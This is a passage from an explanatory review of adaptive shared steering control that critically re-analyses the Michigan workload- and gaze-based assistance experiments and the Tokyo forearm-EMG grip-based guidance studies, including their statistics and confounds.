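The opposite mistake, in which the estimator classifies an overloaded driver as moderately loaded, reduces assistance. The driver can then lower β to 0.10 by pushing. If the driver's eyes are off the road, a hard push would leave β at 0.50 instead of 1.90.

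The effect of the estimator's errors depends on how long each one lasts. The controller averages its workload estimate over one second. If errors were independent from one moment to the next and occurred at the published rate of about one in three, the average would be near 67 for a moderately loaded driver and near 83 for an overloaded one. At full torque, these averages would give β values of about 0.17 and 0.93, close to the intended values.

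The estimator's errors are not independent. Two four-second traces taken half a second apart share three and a half seconds of data, so whatever causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the next. A one-second average does not remove a run of errors lasting several seconds. The F1 score depends on the number of wrong labels but not on how they cluster, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how often a driver would meet the wrong resistance for long enough to matter.

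### How quickly the assistance follows the eyes

The simulated truck is heavy and has a high centre of gravity, and Weng found that a sudden change in estimated workload or gaze could change the steering commands quickly enough to roll it over. The group therefore smoothed both inputs with the one-second average, which adds delay to a measurement that already covers four seconds.

When a driver looks back at the road after looking at the images for at least five seconds, the eyes-on-road fraction starts to rise at once. It reaches 1 only when the last glance at the images has left both the four-second window and the one-second average. The table shows the increment during that time, assuming a constant workload estimate.

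| Time since looking back | Fraction the controller uses | Increment, workload 50 | Increment, workload 100 | Distance at 15 m/s | Distance at 15 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 15 m | 7 m |
| 2 s | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 30 m | 13 m |
| 3 s | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 45 m | 20 m |
| 5 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75 m | 34 m |

The table has two distance columns because the published speeds differ. The 2020 preprint gives 15 mph, and Weng's thesis gives 15 m/s, more than twice as fast. The abstract of the journal version mentions a fixed speed but gives no value. The later estimator paper, which used the same kind of simulator, gives 15 m/s and converts it to around 34 mph, so the preprint's figure is probably a unit error.

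At 15 m/s, the car therefore travels 75 metres before the assistance settles completely, although nearly two-thirds of the increment for an overloaded driver has gone after two seconds. Two seconds is still a long time for someone who has just looked up and seen an obstacle. The workload estimate may also lag because the trace still contains the earlier glances, which could keep the base level near 1 for several more seconds.

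Pushing on the wheel should reduce the assistance faster than a change in workload or gaze does, because Weng describes smoothing only for those two inputs. The push should lower the base level immediately if the estimator classifies the driver as moderately loaded, but pushing has no effect if the estimator classifies the driver as overloaded.

The delay also means that, after a short glance away, the driver feels the strongest extra assistance after looking back at the road. If a driver looks away for two seconds, the increment has reached only 0.08 at moderate workload, or 0.14 at high workload, when the driver looks back. It peaks a second later, at 0.12 or 0.22, and takes another four seconds to disappear.

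A shorter window would respond faster but give the estimator less evidence. The Shanghai system uses one second of data, and its developers report that the likelihoods from its workload models fluctuated considerably, making the assistance fluctuate too. They attribute its low score on the cyclist task partly to the difficulty of detecting brief distractions without smoothing them away.

### Twelve students and a second screen

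The journal abstract reports 24 participants across the experiments, but the comparison between adaptive and fixed assistance used data from 12 students with an average age of 22. A thirteenth took part, but a set-up error spoiled the data. Each student drove four tracks of about three minutes, two with the adaptive scheme and two with β fixed at 1. The image task switched between its two speeds halfway through each track.

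The vehicle moved at a constant speed, and there were no obstacles. In every drive, the automation followed a line 1 m to one side of the centre line to imitate poor localisation. The measurements included the participants' average torque, this time estimated from a model of the steering wheel instead of measured by the sensor on the shaft.

| Measure | 1.5 s task, adaptive | 1.5 s task, fixed | 6.5 s task, adaptive | 6.5 s task, fixed |
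|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping error | 0.28 m | 0.36 m | 0.21 m | 0.26 m |
| Driver's torque | 0.36 Nm | 0.73 Nm | 0.30 Nm | 0.79 Nm |
| Workload rating | 13.96 | 14.08 | 7.83 | 8.71 |
| Trust rating | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.92 | 3.29 |
| Images judged correctly | 93.4% | 91.9% | 94.3% | 96.5% |

Drivers using the adaptive scheme stayed closer to the centre line (p = .019) and applied less torque (p < .001), by 51% with the hurried task and 62% with the leisurely one. They also reported lower workload (p = .044) and higher trust (p = .004). The scheme had no significant effect on how accurately they judged the images. Weng used the right degrees of freedom this time, so these p-values don't need the correction that the first experiment's did.

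The workload result is the weakest. Workload ratings fell by 0.88 with the leisurely task but by only 0.12 with the hurried one, a small fraction of the standard error. The scheme was meant to relieve overloaded drivers, but it did not measurably reduce the workload they felt.

Lane keeping improved consistently but only slightly, by 8 cm with the hurried task and 5 cm with the leisurely one. Drivers were on the same wide road with nothing to avoid, so the improvement is little evidence about crashes.

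The higher trust in the adaptive scheme is also a mixed result. Weng argues that people trust automation more when it performs better, and the adaptive drives did go better, but the automation was equally inaccurate in both schemes. Participants gave higher trust ratings to a system whose errors they could correct with less effort, and that trust might lead them to watch it less closely.

### What produced the improvement

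Weng attributes the better lane keeping to the extra assistance given to drivers who had a high workload and were looking at the images. That explanation does not fit, because the automation was steering towards the wrong line and, without driver input, would have settled about 1 m from the centre. Drivers kept the average error to 0.36 m or less by resisting the automation, and stronger assistance should have made that harder.

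Weng also suggests that drivers applied less torque partly because they trusted the adaptive scheme more and yielded to it. But yielding would have moved the truck towards the automation's line and increased the error, and the error fell. The simplest explanation is that the automation pushed less hard for much of the time, so drivers could correct it with less effort.

The formula can account for only part of that. With the hurried task, drivers should have counted as overloaded, so β should have been at least 1, and higher whenever they looked at the images. The required torque should therefore have been at least as high as under fixed assistance, but it halved. Estimator errors would have lowered β some of the time. If the estimator misclassified a third of the traces as moderate workload, and the drivers were watching the road during all of those, the break-even calculation used for the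 first design predicts an average of about 0.65 Nm, compared with the 0.36 Nm the drivers applied.

Even with the leisurely task, where the formula permits a real reduction, the same calculation gives about 0.5 Nm, while Weng reports 0.30 Nm. The controller in the experiment may have used the preprint's constants, which could have lowered the assistance at smaller torques, or the model that estimated the drivers' torque may have been inaccurate. Either way, we cannot confirm from these numbers that the controller behaved as the thesis describes. The first experiment left a similar discrepancy.

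The experiment also does not show how much each of the three inputs contributed, because it compared the complete design only with fixed assistance at β = 1. The automation had a constant 1 m error, so any scheme that gave way when drivers pushed might have done as well. Weng's torque-only ablation of the first design did not involve gaze. Testing what gaze adds would require a version of the second design without the increment.

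A more basic gap is that the experiment never tested extra assistance in the conditions where it should help. The design added gaze because a driver who looks away needs the automation to keep the vehicle on the road, but the automation in this experiment never located the road correctly. Testing the same drivers with accurate automation would show whether the extra assistance keeps the vehicle on course while they glance at the images. Drives in which the automation failed while the driver was looking away would show what harm the extra assistance does.

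The Shanghai study did include automation that followed the intended path, but its design differs in other ways. It blends steering and throttle commands instead of adding torques at the wheel. The automation's share is the average of a base factor and an increment, capped at 1. In the validation drives, three experienced drivers tried manual driving, full automation, a fixed half-and-half blend and the adaptive blend. The adaptive blend kept the car closer to the lane centre than manual driving or full automation did, and the automation contributed less of the final command than under the fixed blend. Manual driving did worst on the two safety measures, time to collision and time to lane crossing, and the other three modes differed negligibly. Because only three drivers took part, the favourable results are only suggestive.

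The limitations Weng lists for the Michigan work include the young participants, the narrow means of controlling workload and the lack of field tests. Weng also notes that the experiment used the less accurate estimator and that the automation did not adapt to workload. A larger later experiment addressed these last two limitations.

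## The 24-person follow-up: obstacles, speed limits and smaller benefits

A controller can help a busy driver by slowing the vehicle as well as by pushing harder on the wheel. Weng designed a speed limit that adapts to workload and tested it together with adaptive assistance on 24 drivers, the largest group in the thesis. Adaptive assistance again reduced the torque that drivers applied, but lane keeping and workload ratings did not improve as they had in the 12-person experiment.

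### A speed limit that follows workload

In the Michigan simulator, the automation controls the speed and the driver only steers. To measure the effect of speed, Weng first had 12 students drive with fixed assistance under two speed limits, 12.5 m/s (28 mph) and 22.5 m/s (50 mph), while they judged images at the slow or the fast pace. The automation followed the true centre line but could not detect obstacles on it.

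This time drivers filled in the whole NASA-TLX questionnaire, usually scored from 0 to 100. The higher speed limit raised workload from 20 to 33 with the slow-paced image task and from 51 to 58 with the fast-paced one. Lane-keeping error rose by more than 70% at both paces.

At the faster limit, drivers also used less torque to steer around obstacles, about 0.8 Nm instead of 1.5 Nm, but not because the task was easier. Weng thinks they chose gentler paths because the truck came close to lifting its tyres or rolling over. Lower torque can therefore reflect caution as well as comfort.

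The adaptive limit starts from two speeds, both of which depend on the workload w:

F = 22.5 − 0.003 × (w − 50)²

L = 12.5 − 0.001 × (w − 50)²

F is the limit in m/s when the driver isn't pushing, and L is the limit when the driver pushes with 2 Nm, which Weng took here as the most a driver can apply. The limit stays at F until the driver's torque, τ_h, passes a threshold g, which is 0.15 Nm at moderate workload and 0.5 Nm at overload. Beyond that it falls along a curve:

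limit = L + (F − L) × ((2 − τ_h) / (2 − g))²

The speed limit drops further while the steering angle is changing quickly, by up to 2 m/s at moderate workload and up to 0.4 m/s at overload, but never below L. The table does not include this reduction.

| Driver's torque | Limit at workload 50 | Limit at workload 75 | Limit at workload 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Nm | 22.5 m/s | 20.6 m/s | 15.0 m/s |
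| 0.5 Nm | 19.1 m/s | 18.2 m/s | 15.0 m/s |
| 1 Nm | 15.4 m/s | 14.7 m/s | 12.2 m/s |
| 2 Nm | 12.5 m/s | 11.9 m/s | 10.0 m/s |

This rule helps overloaded drivers who push hard on the wheel, whereas the assistance formula gives them nothing. Its mistakes also do less harm. If the estimator wrongly classifies a moderately loaded driver as overloaded, the truck loses up to 7.5 m/s, but the driver can still turn the wheel as easily as before. However, a speed limit works slowly. Braking at 3 m/s², the truck would need two and a half seconds to slow from 22.5 to 15 m/s, which is too long for a driver who looks up one second before an obstacle.

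Weng compared the adaptive speed limit with the two fixed limits in 18 students, again with fixed assistance. Drivers reported about as much workload under the adaptive limit as under the slow one, and much less than under the fast one. Drivers also needed the least torque for lane keeping under the adaptive limit. Lane-keeping error and drive time were between those for the two fixed limits.

A pilot study with eight students then removed workload from the rule, so that only torque and steering rate could lower the limit. With the hurried image task, drivers finished in 80 seconds instead of 105, and their lane-keeping error was 0.57 m instead of 0.45 m. The comparison shows that the workload input slowed the truck and that a slower truck was easier to keep on the line. It can't show that slowing down at busy moments is better than driving a little slower throughout.

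### Twelve drives each

For the combined experiment, Weng recruited 26 students and discarded the data of two, one because of a set-up error and the other because their eyesight was not good enough for the image task. The remaining 24 were 22.5 years old on average. Each drove 12 tracks, one for every combination of two assistance schemes, three speed policies and two image paces, in an order balanced across the group.

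The controller used the more accurate workload estimator, which combines four eye signals. Weng dropped the second design's gaze increment and went back to the formula that Weng and colleagues had tested on eight drivers, because the new estimator already detected the small extra load of the leisurely image task.

The automation could not detect the barrels that stood on the centre line, but otherwise it steered correctly. The method section describes no offset like the 1 m bias in the 12-person experiment, and Weng treats lane keeping here as a stage in which driver and automation hardly disagree.

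### What adaptive assistance changed

The table averages each measure over the six combinations of speed policy and image pace.

| Measure | Fixed assistance | Adaptive assistance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 28.0 | 27.6 | .686 |
| Lane-keeping error | 0.357 m | 0.364 m | .155 |
| Driver's torque, lane keeping | 0.33 Nm | 0.31 Nm | .015 |
| Driver's torque, avoiding obstacles | 1.05 Nm | 0.87 Nm | < .001 |
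| Distance from centre line, avoiding obstacles | 2.68 m | 2.76 m | .091 |
| Images judged correctly | 89.4% | 90.6% | .301 |
| Drive time | 98.0 s | 97.4 s | .007 |

The 5% reduction in lane-keeping torque is about what the formula predicts. A moderately loaded driver who applies 0.33 Nm gets a β of about 0.93, so the two schemes barely differ until the driver applies more torque. The p-value of .015 would also miss the threshold of about .007 that corrects for the seven outcomes Weng tested.

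The 17% reduction at obstacles is much more secure, and its pattern fits the design. The reduction was 26% with the leisurely image task and 9% with the hurried one. The formula gives way less to drivers classed as overloaded, so those who were busiest when a barrel appeared got the least relief.

Even with the leisurely task, adaptive assistance reduced drivers' steering torque less than it should have for a driver under moderate workload. Under the 12.5 m/s limit, drivers needed 1.48 Nm with fixed assistance and 1.03 Nm with adaptive assistance. The break-even calculation used for the first design gives about 0.6 Nm, although it describes a steady push rather than a swerve. One possible explanation is that the workload estimate rose when drivers met obstacles, as Weng found in the 18-person experiment. β would then have recovered just as the driver needed it to fall, which is the feedback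 loop that the first design risked.

Adaptive assistance and the adaptive speed limit also interfered with each other, because both respond to the driver's torque. If a moderately loaded driver needs 1 Nm to overcome fixed assistance, the adaptive speed limit falls to 15.4 m/s. With adaptive assistance, the same driver needs only about 0.53 Nm and the limit falls only to 18.8 m/s, so the truck may pass the obstacle faster. Weng attributes the small saving in drive time to this interaction, and the saving came entirely from drives with the adaptive speed limit.

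### Wide swerves and restarted drives

During obstacle avoidance, drivers were slightly farther from the centre line with adaptive assistance, by 8 cm on average and in five of the six combinations, though the difference could be due to chance. Weng counts a larger distance as worse performance.

A larger average distance from the centre line is not clearly worse, because it is measured only while the truck is at least 1 m from the line to get round a barrel. A driver who leaves plenty of room therefore scores worse than one who almost clips the barrel. A wide swerve would be dangerous on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, but this simulated track had no other vehicles. An extra 8 cm could come from sloppier steering or from drivers leaving a slightly safer margin.

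The study did not treat collisions as an outcome, as a safety trial would have to. When a driver hit a barrel, the experimenter restarted the drive. The published averages cover only drives without collisions, and Weng doesn't report how many restarts each scheme needed, so the results would not show whether one scheme had caused twice as many collisions as the other. Restarted drivers also got extra practice on the same track, which could have improved the results of whichever scheme had more collisions.

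### Speed mattered more than assistance

Grouping the same drives by speed policy produces far larger differences.

| Measure | 12.5 m/s limit | 22.5 m/s limit | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 22.2 | 34.9 | 26.3 |
| Lane-keeping error | 0.28 m | 0.47 m | 0.33 m |
| Driver's torque, lane keeping | 0.34 Nm | 0.34 Nm | 0.28 Nm |
| Driver's torque, avoiding obstacles | 1.34 Nm | 0.70 Nm | 0.82 Nm |
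| Distance from centre line, avoiding obstacles | 2.45 m | 3.00 m | 2.71 m |
| Images judged correctly | 90.5% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| Drive time | 122.5 s | 72.4 s | 98.2 s |

Raising the speed limit from slow to fast increased workload by 12.7 points and lane-keeping error by 19 cm, while switching from fixed to adaptive assistance changed them by 0.4 points and 0.7 cm. Adaptive assistance had its clearest effect on torque at obstacles, but even there the difference between the two fixed speed limits was more than three times as large (0.64 Nm against 0.18 Nm). Some of that difference came from drivers being careful not to roll the truck.

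Most of the adaptive limit's benefit seems to come from driving at an intermediate speed. The drive times under the two fixed limits fit a track of about 1,400 m with ten seconds lost getting up to speed (Weng gives the length as around 1,200 m). On that basis, the 98-second drive time under the adaptive limit corresponds to a fixed limit of about 16 m/s. If workload and lane-keeping error rise in proportion to speed, a 16 m/s limit would give a workload of 26.6 and an error of 0.35 m, close to the 26.3 and 0.33 m under the adaptive limit.

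Lane-keeping torque is the exception, because it was the same under both fixed speed limits but 17% lower under the adaptive one. Average speed therefore cannot explain the drop, and slowing at the right moments may have helped. Adding adaptive assistance to the adaptive limit did not reduce lane-keeping torque further (p = .902), but it did reduce torque at obstacles.

Slowing this truck down would have relieved overloaded drivers far more than adjusting β. But the slow limit added 50 seconds to a drive of little more than a minute, and Weng recommends the fast limit with adaptive assistance when mission time matters most.

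### Why the earlier gains did not return

In the 12-person experiment, adaptive assistance cut lane-keeping error by 5 to 8 cm and lowered workload ratings. The 24-person experiment was large enough to detect gains of that size. Calculated from its published test statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adaptive assistance on lane-keeping error runs from a 3 mm decrease to a 17 mm increase. For workload, it runs from a 2.5-point decrease to a 1.7-point increase.

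The workload result in the smaller sample was barely significant and could be due to chance. The questionnaires also differed, with the 12 drivers giving a single rating for each half of a track and the 24 answering the full NASA-TLX once per track. Chance is a weaker explanation for the lane-keeping result, where the p-value was .019 and the error fell at both paces.

Speed is unlikely to explain the smaller benefits. The 12 drivers travelled at a constant 15 m/s, and the closest condition in the larger experiment was the 12.5 m/s limit, where adaptive assistance improved lane keeping by less than a centimetre at either pace (p = .373).

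The main reason for the smaller benefits is that the automation was no longer biased. The 12 drivers had to push against the automation for the whole drive, so adaptive assistance that gave way could help them stay on the line. With accurate automation and fixed assistance, the 24 drivers applied less than half as much torque and had little to correct except at the barrels. The eight-person experiment supports this explanation. With the fast screen and unbiased automation, adaptive assistance reduced torque only at obstacles, and it did not reduce tracking error while drivers followed the line. Weng also ties the benefits to the size of the disagreement, and claims improvements in workload and lane keeping only when it is large.

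The new estimator may also have contributed to the smaller benefits. The old one misclassified about one trace in three, so it may have given busy drivers relief that the formula was not meant to provide. With the better estimator, these drivers would have received something close to fixed assistance. That would have made the adaptive scheme less useful to them in the hurried task, which made up half of all drives.

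Weng changed the bias, the estimator and the formula together, so the data don't show the effect of each change. Running the same 12 drives with the automation 1 m off line would show whether the bias was responsible. The larger experiment did not measure trust, so the only evidence that drivers trusted the adaptive scheme more comes from the 12-person experiment, in which the automation was always wrong.

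## Assistance set by grip: the Tokyo muscle-sensor experiments

The Michigan formulas treat a hard push on the wheel as a sign that the driver disagrees with the automation. A driver can also resist without turning the wheel, by gripping it tighter and stiffening the arms, and researchers at the University of Tokyo used grip to set the assistance. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020) tested two rules on the same drivers, one that weakened the guidance as the grip tightened and one that strengthened it. They concluded that the weakening rule worked better than the strengthening rule, fixed guidance or no guidance. But their drivers held the wheel so lightly that the weakening rule gave nearly full guidance throughout and the strengthening rule gave almost none.

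### Reading grip from the forearm

The muscles that close the fingers lie mostly in the forearm, and surface electromyography (sEMG) uses sensors on the skin to measure their electrical activity when they contract. Drivers wore a Myo armband, a commercial device with eight such sensors, on their dominant forearm. The system combined the eight readings into one root-mean-square value, a kind of average that ignores whether the signal is positive or negative.

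The strength of the signal differs between people, so each driver first gripped the wheel as hard as possible for two seconds, three times, with ten-second rests. The average signal from the three grips became that driver's reference. Dividing the current signal by the reference gives a normalised grip, g, which is 0 for a relaxed hand and 1 for a grip that matches the reference.

Grip interests designers because it may show how far a driver's arms will yield when the wheel pushes on them. Pronker, Abbink and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating driver time-varying neuromuscular admittance through LPV model and grip force*, found that the stiffness of drivers' arms rose in proportion to grip force. Palings, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Grip Force Scheduled LPV Model of Time-Varying Neuromuscular Admittance*, built an average model from ten people's grip during steady tasks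 and used it to predict how their arms would yield when the task kept changing. But the fit of its predictions did not exceed 55% on average, whereas a model fitted directly to the changing task reached 80 to 90%. Palings and colleagues recommend building a separate model for each driver. The Tokyo system adjusts for each driver's maximum grip but otherwise applies the same rule to everyone.

### Guidance from a near point and a far point

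The automation follows a smooth path through the manoeuvre and compares it with the car's course at two points ahead. The near point is 0.3 seconds ahead and the far point 0.7 seconds ahead, which is about 4 and 10 metres at the experiment's speed of 50 km/h. The guidance torque is

T = K × (0.19 × e_near + 3.8 × e_far)

Here e_near is the sideways distance from the path at the near point, in metres, and e_far is the angle between the car's direction and the path's direction at the far point. Wang and colleagues found the two constants by trial and error and capped the torque at 5 Nm. K has the same function as β in the Michigan equation.

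Suppose the car is 0.5 m off the path at the near point and its heading is 5 degrees off at the far point. With K = 1, the guidance is 0.095 + 0.332, or about 0.43 Nm, and most of it comes from the heading error. (This takes the angle in radians. In degrees the same error would call for 19 Nm.)

The automation can follow its path alone at β = 1 in the Michigan work, but not at K = 1 in the first Tokyo study. There, K = 1 was half the setting that Wang and colleagues used for an automated double lane change, so the driver always had to do some of the steering. The weakening rule sets K = 1 − g and the strengthening rule sets K = g. In the example above, a driver gripping at 20% of maximum would get 0.34 Nm under the weakening rule and 0.09 Nm under the strengthening rule.

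### Ten drivers and five kinds of guidance

The participants were ten men aged 20 to 25, eight of whom drove less than once a week. They sat in a simulator on a moving platform and steered through a double lane change marked by cones, moving into the next lane and back, while the simulator held the speed constant. Each man completed the manoeuvre five times with each of five settings: no guidance, strong fixed guidance (K = 1), normal fixed guidance (K = 0.5), and the two adaptive rules.

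| Setting | Driver's torque | Error after first lane change | Error after second lane change | Grip, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1.10 Nm | 0.44 m | 0.21 m | 8.1% |
| Fixed, strong | 0.60 Nm | 0.34 m | 0.19 m | 8.7% |
| Fixed, normal | 0.79 Nm | 0.40 m | 0.23 m | 7.9% |
| Weakens with grip | 0.66 Nm | 0.28 m | 0.17 m | 7.6% |
| Strengthens with grip | 0.88 Nm | 0.41 m | 0.24 m | 7.9% |

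The two error columns give the distance from the lane centre at the end of each lane change, which Wang and colleagues call lane-departure risk. The lanes were 3.6 m wide, so a centred car 1.8 m wide would have 0.9 m to spare on each side, about twice the largest average error in the table.

The weakening rule had the smallest error after both lane changes. After the first, its error was significantly smaller than that of manual driving or the strengthening rule, but not than that of strong fixed guidance (p = .86). The small difference in torque between the weakening rule and strong fixed guidance was not significant either (p = .49).

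The workload result is weaker still. The weakening rule had the lowest average score on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, but overall workload did not differ significantly among the five settings (p = .22). Only the effort question showed a significant difference. Drivers reported less effort with both adaptive rules than with manual driving, and the difference was more convincing for the strengthening rule.

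The last column of the table explains much of this. Drivers gripped the wheel at about 8% of their maximum whatever the setting. At that grip, the weakening rule gives K = 0.92 and the strengthening rule gives K = 0.08. The experiment was meant to compare two directions of adaptation, but it therefore mostly compared strong guidance with very weak guidance. The guidance always steered towards the correct path, so stronger guidance unsurprisingly helped more.

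Under the strengthening rule, drivers needed 19% less torque than in manual driving, although the average K of 0.08 should have reduced it by only about 5%. They probably gripped harder than average when they steered hardest.

Adaptation may also explain the one clear difference between the weakening rule and strong fixed guidance. Drivers turned the wheel to a peak of 47 degrees on one side with strong guidance, but to 38 degrees with the weakening rule, about the same as in manual driving. If drivers tightened their grip during the swerve, the guidance would have weakened just as it was about to turn the wheel too far. Wang and colleagues report only average grip, so their results cannot confirm this.

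### What a tight grip can mean

Wang and colleagues based the weakening rule on the assumption that a driver who grips harder wants more control. But drivers also grip harder when the task becomes more difficult, for instance in a gust of wind, and then they might welcome more help.

The Tokyo design took its inspiration from a laboratory study that dealt with both cases. Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2017), in *Haptic guidance on demand*, gave eight employees of the European Space Agency a small motorised handle, with which they kept a dot on a winding track. Part of their mathematical model shows why no single direction can suit both cases. Somewhat simplified, the steady error it predicts is

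error = (d + k × b) / (s + k)

Here k is the stiffness of the guidance, s is the stiffness the person contributes, d is an outside push and b is the distance between the guidance's target and the correct one. Stiffer guidance always reduces the effect of an outside push and increases the effect of a wrong target.

The experiment used an outside push of 0.1 Nm, a target error of 0.3 radians and guidance stiffness between 0.5 and 5 Nm per radian. If a person contributes a stiffness of 2 Nm per radian, the push moves the dot 0.04 radians off line with the weakest guidance and 0.01 with the strongest. The target error moves it 0.06 radians with the weakest guidance and 0.21 with the strongest, which is about four times the distance from the centre of the track to its edge.

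The participants behaved much as the model predicts. When the guidance pulled towards a wrong track, those using the weakening rule tightened their grip, which lowered the guidance stiffness by about 2 Nm per radian. They needed 4.8 N less steering force than with strong fixed guidance and 1.8 N less than with the strengthening rule. When the disturbance was an outside push, tightening their grip lowered the stiffness by about 1 Nm per radian when they most needed the guidance. The strengthening rule maintained the stiffness, but participants had to squeeze the handle about 8 N harder than with the weakening rule.

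When the guidance was wrong, participants strayed further off the track with either rule than with weak fixed guidance, which had little power to mislead them. Participants also knew in advance which kind of disturbance to expect, which real drivers would not know.

A tight grip may also signal alarm. *Mapping Grip Force Characteristics in the Measurement of Stress in Driving* traces the idea to anecdotes about combat pilots who gripped the controls so tightly under stress that their fingers turned pale. In *Grip Force on Steering Wheel as a Measure of Stress*, Sahar, Elbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether grip could measure stress by having 21 drivers brake at various intensities on the road. Under the weakening rule, a driver who clutches the wheel in fright gets less guidance. This is useful if the automation caused the fright by steering towards a lorry, but harmful if the automation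 is steering around one. Grip alone cannot distinguish these cases, though comparing the directions in which the driver and the automation push the wheel could at least show that they disagree.

Overriding the guidance by gripping harder also takes effort. In a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Adaptable Haptic Shared Control based on Grip Force*, Hilte (2017) had 18 people steer a dot past obstacles with a joystick while the guidance pulled towards the obstacles. When the guidance weakened as they gripped harder, the torque they needed at the largest obstacles fell from 3.06 to 1.07 Nm, but their grip force rose from 12 to 38 N. They gripped about as hard for small obstacles as for large ones, which suggests they used grip as a switch between strong and weak guidance.

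Participants also tended to relax their hands as soon as they passed an obstacle. The guidance then returned at once and pushed the joystick past the centre line. In a car, the same reflex could swing the vehicle back across its lane. Hilte proposes limiting how fast the guidance can return, while still letting it weaken instantly.

The Tokyo drivers did not use grip as a control in this way. Average grip did not differ significantly between the settings, even though a firmer grip under the strengthening rule would have brought drivers more help. Smisek's participants did squeeze harder under that rule, by about 5 N when nothing was disturbing them, which kept the guidance as stiff as under the weakening rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Tokyo drivers needed more time to adapt.

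How the rule scales guidance to grip may matter as much as practice. In the laboratory study, the guidance stayed at its strongest for the first 1.75 N of grip, then fell to its weakest over the next 9 N. The Tokyo rule spreads the same change over the driver's entire grip strength, so halving the guidance takes half of the driver's maximum grip. Tightening from 8% to 16% of maximum grip lowers K only from 0.92 to 0.84, which would be hard to feel.

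### Eighteen drivers, with and without mental arithmetic

In a follow-up study, *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) tested whether the weakening rule also helps distracted drivers. Sixteen men and two women, with an average age of 23.5, made the same kind of double lane change at 50 km/h. For half the drives, they heard a number every three seconds and had to add it to the one before. They drove with no guidance, with fixed guidance at K = 0.25, and with the weakening rule, five times each with the adding task and five times each without it.

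| Measure | Attentive, manual | Attentive, fixed | Attentive, adaptive | Distracted, manual | Distracted, fixed | Distracted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.7 | 43.0 | 40.6 | 71.4 | 68.1 | 66.2 |
| Error after first lane change | 0.43 m | 0.35 m | 0.37 m | 0.43 m | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Error after second lane change | 0.19 m | 0.21 m | 0.17 m | 0.24 m | 0.22 m | 0.22 m |
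| Driver's torque | 1.03 Nm | 0.73 Nm | 0.63 Nm | 1.03 Nm | 0.72 Nm | 0.64 Nm |
| Grip, share of maximum | 7.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Duration of manoeuvre | 8.6 s | 8.4 s | 8.1 s | 8.7 s | 8.1 s | 8.3 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive guidance reduced workload and lane-departure risk more than fixed guidance did, for both attentive and distracted drivers. The workload scores differed in that direction, but the effect of guidance was not significant (p = .17). The arithmetic task raised workload by 25 to 28 points, and adaptive guidance lowered it by at most five.

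Guidance reduced the error after the first lane change (p < .001). Compared with fixed guidance, adaptive guidance was a negligible 1 cm worse for attentive drivers and 4.5 cm better for distracted drivers. The paper gives two p-values for the comparison in distracted drivers, one below .01 and the other below .1. The smaller one probably belongs to the comparison with manual driving, in which case the advantage over fixed guidance was not significant. After the second lane change, guidance made no significant difference.

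The drivers' preferences were the clearest result in favour of adaptive guidance. In pairwise choices among the three settings, attentive drivers chose it about 74% of the time it was offered, and distracted drivers 79%.

But this comparison has the same flaw as the first study's, to a greater degree. At a grip of about 7%, the weakening rule gives K = 0.93, almost four times the fixed setting of 0.25. The first study also tested strong fixed guidance, and drivers steered about as accurately with it as with the weakening rule. The second study did not test it, so its drivers may simply have preferred stronger guidance.

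Adaptive and fixed guidance may have differed less in strength than the published settings imply. Wang and colleagues describe K = 1 in this study as the full setting for an automated lane change, twice as strong as K = 1 in the first study. But the weakening rule cut drivers' torque by about 38% compared with manual driving, against 40% in the first study, and fixed guidance cut it by 29%, close to the 28% with normal guidance in the first study. The two studies probably used the same strengths on differently labelled scales. If so, adaptive guidance was still nearly twice as strong as fixed guidance, so the effects of strength and adaptation cannot be told apart. Adding drives with K fixed at 0.93 would separate them.

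### Looser hands under fixed guidance

With fixed guidance, distracted drivers gripped the wheel less tightly than with adaptive guidance (p < .05), and they tended to grip it less tightly than in manual driving. They also finished the manoeuvre 0.6 seconds sooner than without guidance. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that distracted drivers loosened their grip and let the fixed guidance lead.

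The evidence for this is weak, though it is a plausible way for a busy person to save effort. The difference between the two kinds of guidance was 0.8 percentage points of maximum grip, while drivers differed by about four points. Distracted drivers with adaptive guidance also finished sooner than manual drivers, without loosening their grip.

If the tendency is real, the weakening rule would encourage it, because looser hands bring stronger guidance. Stronger guidance suits a distracted driver as long as the automation is right. In both Tokyo studies it always was, and it never missed an obstacle or misread a lane. If the automation were biased, as in the Michigan experiments, a rule that guides the most relaxed hands most strongly could do the most harm.

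Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same set-up in *Driver Steering Intention Prediction for Human-Machine Shared Systems of Intelligent Vehicles*, but their paper adds little evidence on this point. They trained a neural network to predict a driver's torque over the next sixth of a second, apparently using data from the same 18 drivers. The network's inputs include the guidance torque and the car's position relative to the path, but not the muscle signal. Its typical error was slightly larger under adaptive than under fixed guidance, at 0.24 against 0.21 Nm for distracted drivers. This might mean that drivers are harder to anticipate when the guidance keeps changing, but Zhou and colleagues tested the network on only six drivers and did not set out to compare the two schemes.

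### Distraction that left the eyes on the road

Adding numbers by ear occupies the mind but leaves the eyes free. It made the task feel much harder but hardly affected steering. Without guidance, the error after the first lane change was 0.43 m with or without the arithmetic, so the guidance had little lost accuracy to restore. Neither study tested distractions that take the driver's eyes off the road, such as reading a message. The system also did not detect distraction. Wang and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and plan to add eye and head tracking.

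Distraction also often occupies the hands, whereas the Tokyo drivers had been trained to keep both on the wheel. If a driver let go with the hand on the armband side, the signal would fall close to zero and K would rise close to 1, so the guidance would be at its strongest, which is appropriate if the automation is right. If the same hand then picked up a phone, the system would treat the grip on the phone as a grip on the wheel and weaken the guidance while the driver was looking at the screen. Pressure sensors in the rim of the wheel would avoid that mistake, and drivers would not have to wear anything.

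## Assistance set by agreement and attention: controllers designed with stability proofs

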